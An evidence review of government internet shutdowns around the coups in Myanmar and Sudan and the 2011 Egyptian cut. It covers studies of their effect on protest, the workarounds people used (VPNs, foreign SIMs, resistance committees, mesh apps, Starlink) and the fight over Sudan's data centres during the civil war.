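Some researchers think that shutdowns backfire. The best-known case is Egypt, where Hosni Mubarak's government cut the internet and mobile phones early on 28 January 2011, after three days of protest. Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, argues that the cut dispersed the unrest, which made it harder to contain. Slee (2011), summarising the evidence from an earlier version of the work, writes that eight separate protests appeared in different parts of Cairo instead of a single gathering at Tahrir Square. People who could no longer follow events on a screen went outside to see what was happening and started protests near their homes. By six in the evening the police had lost control and the government called in the army.

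*The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'* (2013), which draws on interviews with 15 middle-class activists, similarly argues that the cut gave the protests more energy than they would otherwise have had. But these were the best-connected Egyptians, who noticed the loss of the internet most, and they were looking back on a revolution that had succeeded. Hassanpour's evidence has a different weakness. The 28th was a Friday, when midday prayers bring crowds together at mosques all over Cairo, and activists had already called for a day of mass protest. Many separate marches might have formed even if every phone had been working. With only one such day to study, researchers cannot separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the prayers and the call to protest.

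*Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020) compared daily counts of peaceful demonstrations and riots before, during and after shutdowns in African countries between January 2017 and May 2019, using data from ACLED, a database of political conflict. It found no strong, immediate effect on protest in either direction. Protests that were already under way usually continued or spiked after a shutdown began. In Ethiopia, for example, the number of simultaneous peaceful demonstrations peaked in November 2017, before a social media block, and again in December, during the block. Algeria had some of its most frequent protests during a shutdown.

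These before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret because governments cut the internet when they expect trouble, so the days of a shutdown would often have been turbulent anyway. A shutdown that prevented half of an unusually large wave of protest could still appear to have made things worse. Rydzak and colleagues acknowledge this and say they were looking for variables worth studying, not trying to establish a statistical link. The same caution applies to Rydzak's earlier work on India, which found that riots increased more in the days after local shutdowns than during unrest in which the network stayed on, because Indian officials presumably chose the places where they feared riots most.

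*Technology of liberation or control*, a study of Myanmar by the economist Alexander Fertig, handles this problem better. It examines the order that stopped mobile data nationwide in mid-March 2021. The order applied everywhere at once, but it cut off more people in places where many had been online. Fertig modelled mobile signal strength across the country to estimate how many residents of each township had reliable coverage. He then used ACLED's records and more than 17 million Facebook posts to compare the change in protest in well-connected townships with the change in poorly connected ones. In this method, called difference-in-differences, a national trend that affected all townships equally, such as general exhaustion, would cancel out.

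After the mass outage, daily Facebook posts fell by more than half and protest events by about a quarter. For every additional 10,000 connected people in a township, protests fell by a further 8 to 9% in the following weeks, and Facebook posts by 2 to 3%. Fertig found no corresponding effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians. International Crisis Group had reached a similar conclusion from interviews, finding that the mass outage made street protests harder to organise, although the shorter cuts had not.

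Two things could have distorted the result. The first is the massacre in Hlaingthaya, which took place the day before mobile data went off and caused many residents to flee to their home villages. If fear and flight reduced protests most in the cities, and the cities were also the best-connected places, the method would attribute part of that drop to the shutdown. Fertig found that violence did not change more in connected townships, which is some reassurance, but a massacre can also frighten people in the next township. The second is that ACLED depends on reports of protests, and a shutdown makes reports scarcer, especially from places that used to send many. The estimates are also surprisingly large. If each additional 10,000 connected residents reduced protests by 8 or 9%, a township with 100,000 more of them than its neighbour would have lost more than half its protests relative to that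 neighbour. This is hard to reconcile with a national fall of a quarter, unless the effect levels off in large townships or protests would otherwise have been increasing quickly. Fertig (2026) still lists the study as a working paper.

This study remains the best evidence on either coup, and it also covers later shutdowns, which the army imposed as it extended its surveillance, arrested people for their posts and allowed its supporters to flood Facebook with threats. These shutdowns again reduced Facebook activity most in connected areas, but they had no significant effect on protest. Fertig's explanation is that people had stopped discussing politics online, so losing the connection took away little that could help a protest movement. The null result also makes it less likely that the March estimate reflects only missing reports, since later shutdowns would have suppressed reports too. Over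 the longer term, areas with more internet access saw more political violence and military control, according to IPA's *Technology of Liberation or Control*.

The studies disagree less than they first appear to, because rioting increased in India while peaceful demonstrations decreased in Myanmar. A large peaceful march needs a time, a route and some assurance that others will come, whereas a riot can start without any of these. How long the protests had been going on probably matters too. The shutdowns in Egypt and in Myanmar on 6 February came in the first days of movements that were gaining strength, and people may have taken them as a sign that the government was afraid. By mid-March, protesters in Myanmar had faced weeks of gunfire, and losing their main means of organising could have been enough to keep many at home.

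### Hiding the killings

Axios' *Internet blackouts skyrocket amid global political unrest* (2021), published the day after Myanmar's coup, says that authorities use outages to reduce unrest or to hide it. In June 2019, Sudan's forces showed an interest in hiding it. ARTICLE 19 says that they destroyed protesters' electronic devices as well as shutting down the internet, which suggests they knew that a recording can outlast a shutdown.

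If the shutdowns were meant to hide the violence, they mostly failed. On 27 March, with mobile data off across Myanmar, local journalists counted 114 deaths, and the European Union's delegation and the American ambassador condemned the killings. In Sudan, ARTICLE 19 reported by early November that at least 11 protesters had been killed and 150 injured, and footage on social media appeared to show security forces opening fire. Some videos got out when mobile service returned for a few hours on 26 October. The death toll from 17 November also became public quickly, and an American envoy condemned the killings that week.

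A shutdown can still delay evidence, which gives an army some advantage while foreign governments are deciding how to respond. It also leaves fewer recordings of individual soldiers and units, which courts may later need. Death counts omit unreported deaths, so the totals for both countries are minimums.

Whether shutdowns lead soldiers to kill more people is a separate question. Good Authority's *In dozens of countries governments rely on internet shutdowns to hide repression* reports that shutdowns often accompany violent repression. According to Rydzak and colleagues, Anita Gohdes found from casualty records that violence in Syria surged during network disruptions. The surge is striking because disruptions should make deaths harder to record. One possible explanation is that the government cut communications to prepare for offensives, in which case the offensives explain both the disruptions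 and the deaths.

Evidence from Myanmar offers little support for the idea that soldiers needed a shutdown to hide their violence. They killed at least 65 people in Hlaingthaya on a day when phones could still send video, and Fertig found no extra violence in the townships that lost most from the mobile-data cut. In Sudan, the authorities cut many of the remaining fixed lines on 17 November, the deadliest day of protest up to then. They knew in advance that a march was coming and may have prepared for it with more force and a wider shutdown. If so, the cut is evidence of what they expected to happen that day, and as many people might have died without it.

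## How did people communicate and organise during the shutdowns?

How people got round a shutdown depended on what the authorities had left running. While Myanmar's army was only blocking websites, millions of people reached them through VPNs. Once it cut mobile data as well, VPNs were useless without another connection, and people turned to neighbours' fibre lines, foreign SIM cards, phone calls and printed newsletters. In Sudan, where even domestic calls failed for most of the first two days, neighbourhood committees that had helped to bring down Bashir carried messages from door to door. These methods could bring crowds onto the streets, but they were slow and were poor substitutes for mobile payments or for video sent abroad.

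| What the authorities cut | What still worked | Main workarounds |
|---|---|---|
| particular websites and apps | the rest of the internet | VPNs, apps not yet on the blocklist |
| mobile data | some fixed lines, calls, text messages | shared fibre and Wi-Fi, foreign SIM cards, coded messages |
| mobile data and domestic calls | calls from abroad | relatives overseas who passed on messages |
| all internet and telephone service | Bluetooth, broadcasts, paper, speech | offline apps, satellite television, leaflets, messengers, loudspeakers |

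### VPNs and blocked websites

A VPN encrypts traffic on its way to a server abroad, so the user's provider sees only a connection to that server, and a blocklist that names Facebook has no effect. But the encrypted traffic still travels through the same mast, cables and gateway as everything else. If the operator has disabled the APN or withdrawn its routes, the phone can't reach the VPN server either. Speedify (2021), a VPN company, said in February 2021 that people in Myanmar could reach its service except in the hours when the internet was off entirely.

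The most quoted figure for VPN use in Myanmar is a 7,200% rise in demand on 4 February, after the order to block Facebook. Beh (2021), in *Myanmar's internet shutdown*, attributes it to Top10VPN, a London group that studies digital privacy. The group normally compares a surge with the average of the previous 30 days (*VPN Demand Surges Around the World*), so demand was about 73 times its January level. However, few people had needed a VPN in January, and the percentage doesn't show how many had one in February.

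Psiphon's *Shutdown in Myanmar* (2021) gives usage figures, though they are the company's own. Psiphon makes a free tool that gets round censorship by switching among nine ways of disguising a connection. Nearly two million people in Myanmar began using it within a few days, and the number reached five million over the next couple of months. Use jumped on 3 February, the day of the Facebook order, and again on 2 May, when mobile service was restarting. The second jump suggests that many people wanted the tool during the mobile cut but had no connection to run it on.

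Facebook activity also suggests that the block failed at first. According to International Crisis Group, the day's top news story typically drew 50,000 to 80,000 interactions in January and 300,000 to 400,000 in February. Interest in the coup, including among Burmese people abroad, must explain part of the increase, but activity could hardly have grown this much if most users in the country had lost access.

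Many free VPNs were slow or insecure, and International Crisis Group considered them unsuitable for people at high risk of surveillance. Psiphon had to pay commercial networks for every byte it carried, and said it could not sustain surges as large as Myanmar's indefinitely or support several at once. Some people avoided needing a VPN by moving to the encrypted messaging app Signal, which still worked without one in late February.

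### Borrowed connections

After mobile data was shut off in March, people in Myanmar's cities shared the connections of neighbours who had fibre, but rural areas had no fibre to share. When the army began whitelisting apps in April, some users found ways to reach the wider internet through the approved apps, and instructional videos circulated online. International Crisis Group did not publish the details so that the authorities would not block these methods.

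In Khartoum, dozens of people gathered around the tax administration building because somebody had obtained its Wi-Fi password. Index on Censorship, a free-expression magazine, describes young men giving the password to each friend who arrived. Some had travelled a long way to check their email. Cafés with a connection became expensive, and the magazine's reporter booked a hotel room to get online, but the hotel lost its connection on 17 November. Companies fared slightly better than individuals, and the newspaper al-Jareeda got its internet back by signing a new contract in the name of a new company.

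*SIMs to leaflets* (Bhalla, 2021) reports that people in Sudan used roaming services on SIM cards sent from overseas. A roaming phone connects to a local mast, but its data normally runs through a gateway in the card's home country. An operator can therefore stop data for its own customers without stopping it for roamers. Roaming required someone abroad to send a card and someone to pay the charges, so probably only a small minority used it. The operators could also have barred foreign cards, because the phones still needed Sudanese masts.

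A Thai SIM card near Myanmar's eastern border avoided this weakness, because the mast was in Thailand and Myanmar's ministry could not give orders to its operator. Residents of the border town of Phaya Thonezu had long relied on Thai phone and internet lines, according to Eleven Media's *Thailand cuts internet connection in Phaya Thonezu on Feb 21*. The workaround worked only within range of a Thai mast, and it left users dependent on the Thai government. In February 2025 Thailand cut these connections in a campaign against online scam centres. Mon News reports that the widely used AIS network was cut first, with TrueMove and DTAC due to follow within days. Further inside Myanmar, resistance groups later turned to satellite internet.

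### Phone calls and relatives abroad

Several activists told The National that domestic calls did not work for most of 25 and 26 October, although calls from abroad still got through. Sudanese people overseas therefore acted as go-betweens for people inside the country. TAP Magazine's *Sudan's Pro-Democracy Protests* explains that someone who wanted news of a relative elsewhere in Sudan could ask a contact abroad to phone that relative and report back. Hamid Khalafallah, an activist in Italy, told Bhalla that he had been calling his extended family and passing on their messages, and that Sudanese people abroad were also posting information from home on social media.

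Organisers also relied on calls from abroad. In 2019 Mujtaba Musa, who had more than 100,000 Twitter followers, relayed requests from protest sites that were short of water, medicine or blood donations. In October 2021 he could only receive calls from abroad, and he had to wait for one before he knew where to gather. Each message could take several calls. The calls also ran over the operators' networks, where the authorities might be listening. Several people refused to tell The National whether they would protest again, for fear that someone was monitoring calls and messages.

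In Myanmar, calls and text messages usually kept working when mobile data did not. A protester named Hein told Thai PBS World that these had become the most reliable way to communicate outdoors. He and his friends used pre-registered SIM cards and wrote Burmese phonetically in English letters, with code words. A SIM card in somebody else's name hides the user's identity and code words may hide the subject, but the operator still records which numbers call each other and from where. Operators handed such records to the army. Human Rights Myanmar found that, in the first two years after the coup, many people replaced their SIM cards to avoid surveillance and to boycott operators under military control.

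### Sudan's resistance committees

Sudan's resistance committees were neighbourhood pro-democracy groups that emerged under Bashir, organised protests that led to his fall in 2019, and continued to meet during the transition. They normally announced protest dates on social media. After the coup, Bhalla reports, members went from house to house to say where security forces were, give safety advice and hand out flyers, while messengers on motorbikes carried information between areas.

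The activist Mai Abdulmunim told The National that people went door to door to tell others the time and place of a gathering, and that crowds from surrounding neighbourhoods then joined them at assembly points. Kamal al-Zain, who was active in the committees, told Index on Censorship that they also sent text messages whenever the phone network worked. He had feared that few people would turn out and was glad to be wrong.

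Members of an organisation built before the coup already knew and trusted one another, which mattered because a stranger bringing news of a march might have been an informer. They also had practice from 36 days without mobile data in 2019. A committee could call people on its own streets out to protest without waiting for instructions.

Coordinating the committees with one another was harder. The Sudanese Professionals Association usually sent news and instructions to the neighbourhood groups, but without the internet most marchers had no direct contact with it. One marcher, Talal Hamadneel Algizoly, told TAP Magazine that he was getting nothing from the association. A sympathetic channel, Sudan Bukra, planned to broadcast details of the protests, but on a satellite service his family did not use. He still marched on 30 October. This gap between local and national organisation may help explain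 the weak response to the strike a week later.

Myanmar's movement depended more on Facebook, where medical workers launched the civil disobedience campaign on 2 February. International Crisis Group found that in some regional cities protests stopped almost immediately after mobile data went off, because activists could not organise them. On 24 March large crowds marched in several towns in Mandalay and Sagaing regions, apparently because the call for a silent strike that day had not reached them. The army was also shooting protesters by then, so it is unclear how much of the difference from Sudan was due to Sudan's committees.

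### Bluetooth messaging apps

Bridgefy, an app from a Mexican start-up, was supposed to work without an internet or mobile connection. It sends a message by Bluetooth to nearby phones that have the app, and each phone passes it on until it reaches the recipient. This mesh network needs no mast or operator, but it needs enough users close together. Bluetooth usually reaches only tens of metres, so a single street without users can break the chain.

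Reuters' *Offline message app downloaded 600,000 times in hours after Myanmar coup* (2021) reports the first count from the app's maker, Bridgefy. A day later, the company claimed more than a million downloads. Bridgefy compares this with an estimated 22 million social media users in Myanmar, or about one download for every 22 users. Yet on 25 February Beh described Bridgefy and a similar app, Briar, as "not widely used in Myanmar yet". Both accounts are plausible, because people had to be online to download the app, and with the internet back for most of the day they had little reason to use it. The download figures don't show how many people opened it during the longer outage from mid-March.

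People who did use Bridgefy took a risk. Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues (2021), in *Mesh Messaging in Large-scale Protests*, showed that an attacker could track users, map who was in contact with whom, read messages, impersonate anyone, and shut down the whole network with one malicious message. They had first reported these flaws in August 2020. Bridgefy responded that October by adopting the Signal protocol, a respected encryption system, and resumed advertising the app for dangerous situations.

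*Breaking Bridgefy, again*, a 2022 paper by Albrecht, Eikenberg and Paterson, reports that most of the problems remained in the April 2021 version. An attacker could still impersonate users in public messages, and could insert themselves into the first exchange between two people because the app gave those people no way to check each other's encryption keys. The paper also describes a new attack on private messages. The app queued a message and fetched the encryption key a moment later, and in that interval an attacker could substitute their own key. The exploit worked until an update on 14 August 2021, months after Myanmar's longest nationwide cuts. The paper describes protesters' actual use of Bridgefy as "somewhat limited", so the flaws may have harmed few people. There is no public evidence that Myanmar's army exploited them.

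A mesh app user at home may have too few other phones nearby, but the apps also have problems in large crowds, for which they seem best suited. *Amigo*, a 2025 conference paper, explains that phones at a protest constantly move in and out of range and compete for the same radio frequencies, and says that earlier tests failed to reproduce these conditions. *Distributed Accountability in Democracy* (2025) cites findings that Bridgefy had failed under heavy protest traffic. Protesters in Nepal have used a newer app, BitChat, which came out in July 2025. Its security was also criticised on release, according to *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests* (2026), and its developers later updated it.

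### Newsletters, broadcasts and pots and pans

Dissidents in Myanmar were already passing around privately printed journals during the 1988 uprising. They also smuggled out interviews that BBC Burmese and Voice of America broadcast back into the country, according to VICE's *How Myanmar's Journalists Are Defying the Junta*. In 2021 a 30-year-old using the name Lynn Thant started a newsletter called Molotov, choosing the title to appeal to young people. Its makers explain in Global Voices' *Myanmar journalists endure attacks for reporting the coup* (2021) that during an internet cut "people in their homes do not know what is happening on the streets", and that this makes them more afraid.

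Duncan's *As journalists come under fire, Myanmar's underground media grows* describes how students distributed another newsletter, Voice of Spring, in a Yangon market at dawn. One student went ahead, pretending to shop, to check that it was safe. The others then handed copies to vendors and customers and left. The newsletters were only a few pages long so that people could hide them. Readers could pass copies on but had no easy way to reply or report what was happening nearby, and every delivery put somebody at risk of arrest. The army also printed pamphlets to justify the coup, because Facebook had banned it and the shutdown had cut off much of its own audience.

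Broadcasts reached more people than printed material, and nobody had to carry them. Some underground groups in Myanmar broadcast anonymously by radio. Viewers with satellite dishes from the Thai company PSI could watch Mizzima and DVB, two news organisations the army had banned. The authorities couldn't stop the signal at its source, so local administrators in rural areas ordered residents to take down their dishes.

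Sound was the simplest medium. In Khartoum and neighbouring Omdurman, mosque loudspeakers broadcast calls for a general strike on the day after the coup. In Yangon, residents banged pots and pans from their homes every evening, a customary way of driving out evil spirits. Soldiers could hear the noise too, and it could not convey a time or route for a march, but every household could hear that its neighbours also opposed the coup. This gave people some of the assurance about others that Singh considers essential to coordination.

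### Filters, phone searches and the VPN law

Myanmar's authorities first tried to block the VPNs. The ministry sent providers long lists of IP addresses almost every day, and International Crisis Group believes that the orders against unnamed addresses on Telenor's public list were part of this effort. The ministry also had providers block sites offering VPN downloads. The lists eventually covered thousands of addresses, but there were too many VPNs for the censors to keep up. A year later, the effort was still at least partly failing. OONI's *iMAP State of Internet Censorship Report 2022* (2022) found that people could reach both Psiphon and the anonymity network Tor on local networks in the first half of that year.

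From late February 2021, soldiers and police stopped people in the street and searched their phones for VPNs and social media posts. A VPN can hide traffic from an operator, but a soldier searching the unlocked phone can still see the app. Context reported in 2022 that people risked arrest if security personnel found a VPN or a banned social media site. Higher data prices and new taxes on SIM cards also made the internet unaffordable for many people. A teacher who had fled the country could speak to her mother only when a neighbour with a VPN was free to help.

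The technical block became far more effective on 30 May 2024. Human Rights Myanmar's *The Great Firewall of Myanmar* reports that a domestic company, Mascots Group, built a new system with technology from the Chinese firm Geedge Networks. The system uses deep packet inspection, which examines the traffic itself and can recognise the patterns of a VPN protocol, so moving a VPN to a new address no longer helps if its traffic looks the same.

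The group compared activity on 332 important Facebook pages before and after the block. Public interactions fell by 31% in June, 22% in July and 37% in August, a loss of about 53 million over the three months. The block is the most likely main cause because many VPNs stopped working immediately, but without a comparison group it is hard to separate its effect from those of the war and power shortages. About two-thirds of the activity continued, from people who found a working VPN and from users abroad. A market in resold VPN access developed, and there were reports of scams and intercepted data.

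Myanmar's military government enacted its Cybersecurity Law on 1 January 2025. TechRadar's *Myanmar's 'digital dictatorship' aims to criminalize VPNs* reported that a draft from early 2022 would have punished people for using VPNs. The final law is milder and allows people to provide VPNs, but only with the government's permission. A provider that applied would be submitting to the same authorities whose blocks its customers want to evade. The law also covers offences by Myanmar citizens living abroad, so it could apply to an emigrant who runs an unapproved VPN server for relatives at home.

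It is unclear how often the authorities had used the VPN provisions by 2026. They were already acting against ordinary users before the law passed: they had been searching phones for nearly four years, and the new filters had been running for seven months. The law probably matters more for the resellers who appeared after the 2024 block, because the authorities can now charge them with a specific offence.

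### Payments, speed and evidence

None of the offline methods could replace mobile payments. Al-Zain's work at a private company stopped because it depended on transferring money online. Other Sudanese who had begun selling ice cream, handicrafts or beauty services through Facebook and Instagram during the pandemic lost access to their customers. Some online journalists in Khartoum became taxi drivers. Bhalla cites a Top10VPN estimate that the first 11 days cost Sudan nearly $43 million. This looks too low, because telecom companies alone reportedly lost $6 million a day, which would be $66 million over the same period.

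The armies needed electronic payments as well. The outage closed Myanmar's entire banking system on the morning of the coup, and International Crisis Group believes that disruption like this forced the army to restore service by early afternoon. Banking apps were later among the first services the army whitelisted.

People could record abuses during a shutdown and publish the evidence later. Khine's *The Tatmadaw can't turn back the clock on Myanmar's news industry* describes citizens filming soldiers and police and publishing the footage when they next had a connection. In Sudan, the Institute of Development Studies found that people quickly shared videos, images and statements about the violence once service began to return on 18 November. But less material came out of Myanmar after the March cut, and security forces there disabled or destroyed private CCTV cameras when they entered an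 area.

Some footage was useful only if people saw it at once. Before the nightly internet cuts began in Myanmar on 15 February, residents livestreamed police raids, and in some cases so many neighbours came out that the police had to back off. Once the cuts began, the police could make arrests while the internet was off. A video posted the next morning came too late to bring neighbours out, though it might help a court one day.

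## Who controlled the networks once the coups led to civil war?

Civil war divided control of the networks in both countries. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) captured the main operators' data centres in Khartoum and, in February 2024, very probably used them to shut down mobile service across most of the country, including areas the army held. Myanmar's army kept the operators' central sites and cut off townships where it was losing ground. People in both countries turned to Starlink, a satellite service that neither army could switch off at its source, although its American owner, SpaceX, could.

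### The data centres in Khartoum

Sudan's war began on 15 April 2023, after a dispute over plans to merge the RSF into the army. The RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, had been Burhan's deputy. On the first day, RSF fighters took the part of central Khartoum where Zain, MTN and Sudani had their data centres, according to Radio Dabanga's *RSF denies being behind communication blackout in Sudan*. Global Voices' *Internet shutdowns in Sudan allow the bypass of regulations* says the RSF announced its takeover of Sudatel's data centre only in December. Both accounts may be right if the RSF held the neighbourhood for months before claiming the building. Burhan's government moved to Port Sudan, on the Red Sea, and kept control of the regulator, the TPRA.

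The RSF left the data centres running for more than nine months. *Internet Lifeline Sudan* (Lanfranchi, Yassien and Elmurtada, 2024) suggests that both sides may have wanted to preserve the service for their own use. The exception was Darfur, in the west, where Zain's network returned to Nyala in November 2023 after an outage of more than a month, and to El Fasher after more than three months (Radio Dabanga, *Zain restores mobile and internet services in Darfur cities as shelling persists*).

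A phone mast cannot normally connect a customer without the operator's central database of SIM cards. Zain kept its database for the whole country in Jabra, in southern Khartoum. Engineers quoted in Sudan Tribune's *RSF shut down Sudan's telecoms network* (2024) said that the operators' emergency backups were in Khartoum too. Zain's customers in army-held Port Sudan therefore depended on a database in RSF-held territory.

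### The blackout of February 2024

On Friday 2 February, MTN's connectivity fell to zero and Sudani's nearly to zero, according to NetBlocks data cited in The EastAfrican's *RSF brings down telecoms networks across Sudan, sources say* (2024). Zain kept working in some areas at first, but two telecoms sources and the state news agency said the RSF had forced it to stop serving Port Sudan and River Nile state, both under army control. If they were right, the RSF was selectively cutting off areas held by its opponent. On Wednesday 7 February Zain went down everywhere, leaving only some of Canar's and Sudatel's fixed lines working, according to Radio Dabanga's *Communications blackout*.

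| Operator | Went down | Service began to return | Length of outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudani | 2 February | 12 February, mostly in army-held areas | 10 days |
| Zain | 7 February | 2 or 3 March | about three and a half weeks |
| MTN | 2 February | end of May | nearly four months |

Other accounts give different dates. Reuters' *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (2024) cites industry sources who say the RSF began the shutdown on 5 February, but the NetBlocks data show two networks down by then. *ETC Situation Report #16* (2024), from the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, a UN-led group that provides communications for aid agencies, dates a "total" blackout to 3 February. That is too early, because Zain was still connecting some customers. MTN Group's *Financial results for the six months ended 30 June 2024* (2024) describes a shutdown of "approximately three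 months", although the dates it gives allow for almost four.

Lanfranchi and colleagues estimate that almost 30 million people lost internet and telephone access. Banks had largely stopped functioning, so many people depended on payment apps to buy food. In parts of Khartoum, traders charged a 30% commission to turn a bank transfer into cash, according to Radio Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan*. Volunteer kitchens could not pay their suppliers, and one volunteer told Reuters that no trader would give them food for free.

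### Who turned off the generators?

Zain's managing director, Al-Fateh Erwa, gave the most specific account. He said that the RSF "simply switched off the generators" powering the database in Jabra, and that his company had received no order from the government or anyone else to cut service. He said the RSF believed Zain had disconnected Darfur on purpose, when the real causes were wrecked masts, damaged fibre and a lack of power. Zain had asked the RSF for fuel and safe passage for its engineers. The RSF agreed but did not follow through, and later demanded that Zain restore service in Darfur before the rest of the country could have it back.

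Erwa was a lieutenant general in the security services, so he may have had some sympathy for the army. But four industry sources gave Reuters a similar account, saying that RSF soldiers had threatened a blackout unless engineers restored service in Darfur.

The RSF denied cutting the networks. Its legal adviser, Mohamed El Mukhtar, pointed out that Sudani and MTN had cited technical failures. He also argued that the RSF had controlled the sites since the start of the war and would have cut the networks "from day one" if it had wanted to. That argument is weak, because the dispute over Darfur gave the RSF a motive in February that it did not have in April 2023. The companies' statements are also weak evidence, because their staff were working among RSF soldiers and had good reason not to name the RSF.

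Hossam Osman, an engineer who had worked for Zain, raised a more serious objection. He told Radio Dabanga that no one had threatened to keep the north and east offline until Darfur was reconnected, though he didn't rule out a political cause. The press-freedom group CPJ (2024) could not determine who was responsible, but it was writing on 5 February, three days before Erwa spoke. Three separate companies are unlikely to have suffered unrelated faults within a week, all at sites held by the same force. The RSF very probably shut the networks down, though its exact demands are less certain.

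### Buildings against legal authority

In 2021 the TPRA's instructions had prevailed over three court rulings, but in February 2024 the TPRA could do little except publicly accuse the RSF. Although it still licensed the operators and the emergency laws still favored the army, it could not restart a generator in Jabra by issuing a directive. Erwa said that restoring service required only that his technicians get back to "the operation buttons", but a few soldiers at the door were enough to stop them.

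The RSF reportedly wanted service restored in Darfur, but its soldiers in the data centres could not do that. Repairing masts there took fuel, spare parts and engineers willing to travel through a war zone. The blackout also disconnected the RSF's own territory. According to Lanfranchi and colleagues, service in April was still weak or absent in Khartoum and Gezira, while parts of the army-held east were back online. Osman said that the army and the RSF each had its own communications network, so their commanders could still talk when civilians could not.

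The army had an advantage because it held territory where the operators could build replacements. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan's internet partially restored* (2024) reports that Sudani's engineers activated a temporary data centre in Port Sudan, and that most cities regained some access to Sudani's network on 12 February. The service was slow and patchy at first. The government also spoke of rerouting the network "through the sea". Ammar Hamouda, a telecommunications specialist, objected that submarine cables have nothing to do with communications inside Sudan. He was right about the immediate problem, since the operators had lost their central equipment and a new route abroad would not have replaced it.

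Zain also found a way to restore service without the captured buildings. Its existing supplier estimated that new hardware would take six to nine months, according to TechInformed, a trade publication. Zain instead moved its charging system, which checks a customer's credit before allowing a call or data session, to software running on Amazon's cloud. Service resumed 18 days after it signed the contract. These figures come largely from Zain and the software vendor. The article also reports a 40-day outage, which is longer than the dates of Zain's return suggest, perhaps because it counts the days until most customers were back. Zain also opened a data centre in Port Sudan, and its Sudanese customers rose from 5.2 million to 10 million in the second quarter of 2024, according to Telecom Review. Zain no longer depended on one building in Khartoum, partly because it now relied on an American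 cloud provider. No Sudanese force could raid that provider, but the provider could close Zain's account.

MTN took the longest to recover. Its service revenue in Sudan for the first half of 2024 was almost 82% lower than a year earlier, after adjusting for exchange rates.

### The army's alleged cuts, and Sudan in 2025 and 2026

The army's opponents accuse it of having shut down networks first. Hadhreen, a Sudanese aid initiative, said after an investigation that army leaders had directly ordered shutdowns in large areas of Darfur and Kordofan since the beginning of the war. Africa Intelligence's *Starlink proves to be double-edged sword for Hemeti* (2026) likewise reports that Burhan ordered the networks shut down from the outset. Any such order can't have applied to the whole country, because most of central and eastern Sudan stayed online for months. It could have covered the west, where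 the outages were, but looters and fighting had also done enough damage there to explain many of them, and nobody has published an order like the one that leaked in November 2021.

Once Sudani was running from Port Sudan, the army could choose which areas got service back. The resistance committees of Hasaheisa, in Gezira, accused the army of withholding the network from their state and others under RSF control. The pattern of restoration fits the accusation, but it also fits a hurried repair that began with the areas engineers could reach.

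The army recaptured Khartoum in March 2025, and the government has since moved back there, according to UNN's *Return of the "government of hope" to Khartoum*. The RSF had blacked out the country from Khartoum, but by the time the army retook the city, the operators depended on it less. The RSF still controlled service in Darfur. Madibu's *Three Years of Blackouts in Western Sudan* quotes a Zain employee who said in early 2026 that networks were completely down across the region. Zain had been working in West Darfur until RSF authorities there decided to cut it off two or three months earlier. The company was ready to restore service "today, not tomorrow" if the authorities agreed. Before the cutoff, people had travelled from other states to El Geneina, West Darfur's capital, to recover their bank accounts.

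Operators' announcements are a poor guide to whether phones worked. Zain's network reportedly returned to El Fasher in November 2023, and Sudani promised to reconnect the city the following March. But Pan-African News Wire's *Three Years of Silence* (2026) reports that Mohamed Suleiman Atim, a newspaper editor from El Fasher, said his phone had been useless for 1,000 days when he found a signal in Port Sudan.

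### Myanmar's disconnected townships

After 2021, resistance forces and ethnic armies captured much of Myanmar's countryside, but the army kept the cities from which operators ran their networks, holding Yangon, Mandalay and the capital, Naypyidaw. It could therefore have operators disconnect a township that its own officials could no longer enter. In September 2021 mobile data went off in parts of Chin State and of the Sagaing and Magway regions, where armed resistance was strong, and local shutdowns like these became a regular part of the war. Access Now counted 85 shutdowns in Myanmar in 2024, more than in any other country. The count is a poor measure of severity, because a shutdown can count once whether it lasts a day or all year.

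The resistance could not reach the operators' central equipment, so it attacked phone masts. From September 2021 its fighters blew up many belonging to the army-linked operator Mytel. This cost the army revenue and made it harder for soldiers and informers to use their phones, but residents lost service too. Fighting and air strikes damaged other masts. A mast also gives much less control than a data centre, because destroying one cuts off only a few villages, and whoever destroys it can't turn it back on when the area changes hands.

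Where the operators' networks had stopped working, resistance groups and shopkeepers set up satellite dishes and shared the connection over local Wi-Fi. These small networks let people get online despite the army's orders to the operators, but most of them relied on the same foreign company.

### Starlink

A Starlink dish sends data to a satellite passing overhead, which relays it to a ground station, often in another country. The connection bypasses local operators' masts, databases and gateways, so neither the TPRA nor Myanmar's ministry can stop it with a directive. Soldiers can still seize the dish or charge people to use it. Unlike them, SpaceX can refuse service to a particular account or area.

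Smugglers brought Starlink dishes into Sudan through Libya, South Sudan and Eritrea, according to a reseller quoted by AFP in TRT World's *Smuggled Starlink dishes bring internet lifeline in war-torn Sudan*. Buyers had to activate them abroad because of the legacy of American sanctions. By the time of the February blackout, Starlink was the main connection in large parts of Darfur and Kordofan. An hour online there cost 1,000 to 3,000 Sudanese pounds, or up to about $2.50.

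The RSF made money from Starlink access. In one village southeast of Khartoum, its fighters set up a dish in the square each morning and left in the evening with the takings. An internet café owner elsewhere said they charged him 150,000 pounds (about $140) a day for permission to offer Starlink. Global Voices mentions reports of a kind of tax on the service in El Geneina. Africa Intelligence reports that the RSF also uses its terminals to run military operations.

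The army-aligned government banned the dishes in December 2023, but in late February 2024, with the operators' networks down, the army said it would donate some to residents of Omdurman. Global Voices interprets the offer partly as an attempt to repair the army's reputation after its own shutdowns. The ban had achieved little. It made users in army territory more vulnerable to arrest or confiscation, but the army could not enforce it in RSF areas, where it most wanted to stop their use.

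SpaceX could have disconnected those dishes. None of the plans advertised on its website allowed the use AFP found in Sudan, and the company did not answer AFP's questions. But blocking a whole area would have cut off the families queuing in the square along with the fighters who owned the dish. Lanfranchi and colleagues warn that any crackdown on Starlink would risk a humanitarian disaster, because many people had no other connection. To disable only the RSF's terminals, SpaceX would have had to identify them, and the same dish often served both soldiers and civilians.

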